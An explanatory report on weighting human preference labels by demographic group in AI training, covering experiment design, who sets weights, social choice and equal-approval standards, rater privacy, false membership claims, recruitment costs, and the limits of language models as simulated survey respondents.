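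The other studies used different measures, so comparisons with them are rough. Democratic Preference Optimization's weighted model won 52% of comparisons with the unweighted one, 2 points above chance. The moderators' juries in the jury-learning study reversed 13.6% of a classifier's decisions, but that study changed the model as well as the jury. Negatively correlated sampling had by far the largest effect, raising win rates by roughly 20 to 40 points, but it was tested with a simulated rater that had a single clear goal, which is a favorable case. For a developer who wants a model to reflect more people's values, varying the responses looks like a better first step than adjusting weights.

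The average effect can be small even when the effect on particular prompts is large. If a weight reverses the model's answer on one prompt in 100 and changes nothing else, the average moves by at most 0.01, even if that prompt matters a lot to the group. Strong optimization makes such reversals more likely when support is nearly even, as in the earlier 54 to 46 example. None of these studies reports results for the prompts where extra weight would change the winner.

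The models in these experiments also differ from the ones most people use. Ali and colleagues chose uncensored models with a lot of toxicity to remove. A chatbot that already avoids toxic language could not improve by 0.242, whoever rated it. Agis Lerner and colleagues used classifiers, which predict judgments rather than write answers.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would train copies of one large, capable model on the same preference labels and change only the group weight. Researchers could count each minority label once, twice and four times, and train another copy on minority labels alone to show the largest effect weighting could have. Every copy would need the same number of training updates, and the researchers would have to repeat each run to measure how much results vary by chance.

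The candidate responses should come from negatively correlated sampling, and a pilot study should confirm that members of each group can find responses they like among them. Real raters from the groups would choose between responses to the same prompt, so the researchers would not have to build pairs from different people's ratings. Some raters should label the same comparisons twice, so the researchers can separate stable preferences from mistakes.

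An especially important control is to train a second model with the same weights assigned to raters at random. This model would have the same effective sample size as the group-weighted one, but its weights would be unrelated to group. If it changed as much as the group-weighted model did, the change would not be due to representing the minority.

Each judge should belong to one of the groups but have supplied none of the training labels. The judges would compare answers from the weighted and unweighted models, on both contested and ordinary prompts, without knowing which model produced which answer. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 independent comparisons per group, while detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900.

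If weighting works as its advocates hope, raising the minority's weight should make the minority's judges prefer the model more often, especially on prompts where the two groups want different answers. The majority's judges should prefer it less often on those prompts. If both groups preferred the weighted model equally, it would probably just be a better model. If neither group could tell the models apart even when the minority supplied all the labels, the developer would need to change the responses or the training method before debating the weights.

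## Who sets the weights and who supplies the labels

A careful training experiment could measure how a given weight changes a model, but it couldn't settle whether the weight is right, because that depends on whom the model is for. The developer also needs enough real members of each group who are willing to say they belong to it.

### Whose preferences count

Suppose the minority in the example with 100 raters makes up 25% of a chatbot's users, a third of the country's population, and 60% of the people affected by a certain kind of answer. Any of these three groups is a defensible target population.

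| Target population | Minority's share | Share preferring A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 25% | 51% | A |
| The whole country | 33% | 47% | B |
| People the answer affects | 60% | 32% | B |

The labels are the same in every row. Collecting more of them would make the percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which row to use.

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, whose attendees wanted public feedback to influence AI evaluations. They considered several versions of "the public". Records of chatbot use show what people do, but not why they asked a question or what happened afterwards, and they leave out everyone who doesn't use chatbots. Paid study participants can answer more detailed questions, but a typical academic study pays at most $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and the attendees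 were unsure how this affects who takes part. A developer could also accept reports from anyone, though people with a grievance or spare time are probably more likely to send them.

The choice between users and the public could matter. One speaker at the workshop showed polls in which AI experts and users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. The polls measured attitudes to AI, so they don't prove that users and the public would choose different responses.

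A developer that sets the weights itself knows its product and can decide quickly, but it has a commercial reason to favor paying customers, as in the Pell Grant example. Personalization would let users decide for themselves, but it gives no say to people affected by answers given to someone else. The people who bear a harm know most about it, though someone still has to identify them. A public body could claim a mandate that a company lacks, but some governments would prefer a minority to count for less, and a chatbot sold worldwide would have to answer to many governments. A citizens' panel chosen by lot would be more independent, but its organizers would have to set quotas, which again means choosing a population.

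Splitting the job of setting weights between two parties would make it harder for either to pick a weight because of the result it produces. An outside panel could choose the target population and the groups, and the developer's statisticians could then calculate the weights.

### The case for explicit rules

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should draw on social choice theory to decide how to collect and combine conflicting feedback. Developers who pool labels already use a voting rule, usually without having chosen it. Theorists have studied the properties of such rules for decades, so people can debate the rules before anyone knows which responses each rule favors.

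The choice of groups can determine whether A or B wins. Suppose a developer gives every group equal weight. With one majority group and one minority group, average support for A in the 80/20 example is 37.5%, so B wins. If the developer divides the majority into three groups, each still split 65 to 35, the average rises to 51% and A wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Population weighting avoids this flaw because the three smaller groups would share the original group's weight.

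A developer who tries several weights after seeing the labels can also get whichever answer it wants, since the answer in the example changes at a minority weight of 1.5. Publishing the weighting rule before collecting the labels removes most of that freedom, and therefore much of the worry about manipulation that makes pooling attractive.

Explicit rules can't settle everything. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so every rule has some defect. Voting theory also usually takes the set of voters as given, while the main dispute here is about who the voters should be.

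### Equal approval from each side

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard for controversial topics that does not depend on how large each side is. People on each side judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, given that it may also include others. Under this standard, which Stray calls "maximum equal approval", the same percentage of people on every side approve of the best answer, and that percentage is as high as possible.

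Suppose one side of a dispute has 80 people and the other has 20, and they judge four possible answers.

| Answer | Larger side approving | Smaller side approving | Everyone approving | Lower of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90% | 20% | 76% | 20% |
| X | 30% | 85% | 41% | 30% |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Z | 75% | 65% | 73% | 65% |

Counting everyone equally selects W, which most of the smaller side considers unfair. Requiring equal approval percentages on both sides selects Y and rules out Z, even though more people on each side approve of Z. It would be better to choose the answer with the highest approval on its least satisfied side, which is Z. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which seems to allow Z.

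In that form, the standard resembles the max-min objective but avoids comparing reward scores between groups, since 65% approval means the same thing on both sides. It also suits political topics better than an ordinary preference label, which records only which response a person preferred. A person can dislike an answer's conclusion and still agree that it represents their view fairly.

The standard has its own weaknesses. Somebody has to decide what the sides are and whether a view with very little support counts as one. People can also gain by withholding approval. If the smaller side approved only of X, the other three answers would have 0% approval on that side and X would win, even though most of the larger side considers it unfair. Some decisions have no balanced option, such as whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it. Stray describes the method as a default for cases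 where nobody has more specific knowledge, which is a reasonable limit.

### Recording raters' identities

Weighting labels by group requires records of raters' group membership, and these records create risks for raters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which describes a method that needs such records, warns about privacy, informed consent and the chance that someone could identify raters from their demographic details.

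That risk grows quickly as a developer adds attributes. If PRISM's roughly 1,400 participants with usable data were spread at random across the 2,187 combinations in the earlier example, about half would be alone in their combination. Real people cluster in common combinations, so fewer would be alone, but those who were would tend to come from the small groups that weighting is supposed to help.

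The weights can reveal raters' demographics even if the demographic columns are removed before the data is shared. In the earlier raking example, women without degrees had a weight of 1.62 and men without degrees had a weight of 2.76. Anyone who knew how the developer had calculated the weights could work out a rater's gender and education from the weight alone.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, or data about their health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and scientific research can be another with suitable safeguards. Age, gender and education aren't on the restricted list, but the ordinary rules on personal data still cover them. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if a rater would lose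 paid work by refusing, and the rater can withdraw it at any time.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending that permission to other AI systems and models. Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems under the 2024 text, and it isn't obvious that matching a population's preferences counts as correcting bias. A developer would therefore probably still need the raters' consent. Raters who refuse could stay in the pool with a weight of 1, but if members of one group refuse more often, the developer will underestimate that group's share of the labels.

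### False claims of membership

Raters may also lie about their group to qualify for paid work or to gain influence. If minority labels count four times as much, a majority member who claims to belong to the minority quadruples their influence. Methods that don't need group records, such as Kim and colleagues' proportional method, remove this incentive.

Even a low rate of false membership claims can distort the recorded preferences of a small group. Suppose a panel of 10,000 people includes 100 members of a group, and 10% of them prefer response A, compared with 65% of everyone else. If 1% of the others falsely claim membership, about half the recorded members are impostors, and the recorded share preferring A rises to 37%. If 3% do, the share rises to 51%, and the group appears to prefer A. Giving the recorded group more weight would then push the model away from what the real members want.

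Pollsters already have this problem with opt-in surveys, which anyone can join. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, reports that fake respondents, including bots and people trying to make money, particularly distort estimates for Hispanic adults and young people. In Pew Research Center's example, someone running five bot accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could in theory earn $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, where each person has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, a cheat could earn about $22.

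Screening helps only a little. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) compared trap questions, an automated prescreening service and matching respondents to voter records. The first two improved data quality somewhat, but matching did not reduce error. Matching also requires people to reveal their identity, so stronger checks against impostors can reduce genuine members' privacy. Limiting how often each person can take part, as Pew does, is probably a better defense than trying to catch impostors later.

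### The cost of recruiting a small group

The table estimates the cost of finding 95 members of a group, enough to detect a 20-point gap on one comparison, and having them all label the same 90 comparisons. It assumes that:

- the group is as common on the recruitment platform as in the population
- a one-minute questionnaire identifies members, and half of them agree to take part
- each comparison takes two minutes
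- everyone earns $10 an hour, including for the questionnaire
- the platform adds a fee of one third
- nobody lies about their membership.

| Group's share of the population | People screened | Screening pay | Labeling pay | Total with fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,900 | $320 | $2,850 | $4,200 |
| 1% | 19,000 | $3,170 | $2,850 | $8,000 |
| 0.1% | 190,000 | $31,670 | $2,850 | $46,000 |

For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the cost is trivial compared with that of training a large model. Finding the people is harder, because 19,000 people is nearly as many as took part in all of HUMAINE. A random pool of 40 people, the size of OpenAI's in 2022, would have a two-in-three chance of including nobody from such a group. For a group that makes up 0.1%, a developer would have to work with community organizations or accept far fewer raters.

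The estimate also covers only opt-in raters. According to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a 10-minute survey of 1,000 people. At $20,000, that is $120 per hour of respondents' time. Recruiting and using the 1% group at that rate would cost about $72,000.

Members of small groups may also have to do more of the work. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* acknowledges that its method can place this burden on under-represented raters, and calls for fair pay. Paying them more per hour would be fair, but it would also give other people a stronger incentive to pose as members of these groups.

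### Language models as stand-ins

A developer who can't find enough members of a group could ask a language model to answer for them. Pew Research Center tested this with "digital twins", simulated respondents whose answers a language model generates from a profile. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that these synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. In another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they report that the simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

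Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a separate test in which the simulated sample was off by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total, so an accurate overall figure doesn't show that a model represents each group accurately. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the overall error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Verasight is a survey company, so it has an interest in whether AI can replace human respondents.

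Verasight's model pulled every group towards an even split, while Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated group differences. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error in one experiment. It used 59 survey questions about economics to compare three pretrained models with versions of the same models later trained to act as assistants. Each model played individual members of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The pretrained models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the assistant versions roughly doubled them.

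Doubling the differences could change the winner. In the earlier partial-pooling example, it turned a near tie into a win for B. A developer who estimated those differences from simulated raters could therefore give the minority too much weight because of a stereotype.

A model's errors can also differ by demographic group when it judges text, a task closer to what preference raters do. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were with those of 971 human raters. Without demographic instructions, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group tended to move its ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness.

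When a model answers on behalf of a group, the disagreement within that group can disappear. In one example, four women rated a comment about abortion laws. Two called it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. A Llama model told to answer as a woman gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the upper half of the scale. Four people are too few to establish what women in general think, but their answers don't support the model's near-certainty.

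Matching a group's answers one question at a time is not enough either. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey for ten groups. They tried to make a small model, Phi-3, answer like each group, either by describing the group in the prompt or by using versions of the model trained on Reddit posts by the group's members. Both methods generally brought the answers to individual questions closer to the real ones.

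The researchers then checked whether the same pairs of answers rose and fell together across groups in the simulated and real data. For example, groups that put more importance on family might also put more on respect for authority. The correlation between the simulated and real patterns was 0.16 with prompts and 0.09 with the retrained models, whereas two random halves of the human data matched almost perfectly, at 0.999. A simulated group could therefore look right on each topic while combining opinions in ways that no real group does. Larger models may do better.

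Other tests with persona prompts have also been discouraging. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that adding demographic details did not consistently improve results on American survey questions, and accuracy sometimes fell noticeably for groups with few respondents.

### Predicting a group instead of playing its members

Language models predict a group's answers better when a researcher asks for them directly than when the models play individual members. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) explains that estimating a group's average is easier than simulating individuals, which requires reproducing the whole range of opinion within the group. In the experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 put about 14% of answers in the wrong category on average when it predicted the percentages directly. Assuming that every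 answer was equally popular would misplace 27%, and the assistant models that played individuals misplaced 37% to 46%.

Prolific, which supplies human participants for research, found a similar difference in a survey of 996 Americans. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating individuals from demographic profiles produced three times as much error as asking the model for the overall result.

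Direct predictions might therefore help a developer decide which prompts to show to real members of a group, but they are less suitable as replacements for the members' labels. A model's training data may include many polls on a familiar question, but nobody has polled the public on two newly written chatbot responses. In Verasight's test, the simulated sample came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

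Human labels can correct the predictions. Suppose a model predicts that a group will prefer the more cautious response in 60% of 1,000 comparisons. Members of the group then label a random 100 of these and choose the cautious response in 40%, whereas the model predicted 58% for the same 100. Subtracting this 18-point error from the overall prediction gives a corrected estimate of 42%. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* takes this general approach, using human labels to correct model answers that may be inadequate. The correction is only as reliable as the human sample, so the developer still has to recruit members of the group.

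### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can't judge any of these choices without information from the developer. They would need the full preference data to work out how much influence each group had, and Lambert says no open model has been released with that data.

A developer could publish most of what matters without exposing individual raters. It could name the target population and say who chose it, define the groups, and give each group's number of raters, share of the total weight and effective sample size. It could merge very small groups in the published figures if a count might identify someone. It should say how it checked raters' group membership and how many of each group's labels came from language models. Otherwise, a group with 10,000 simulated labels and 10 real members could look well represented.
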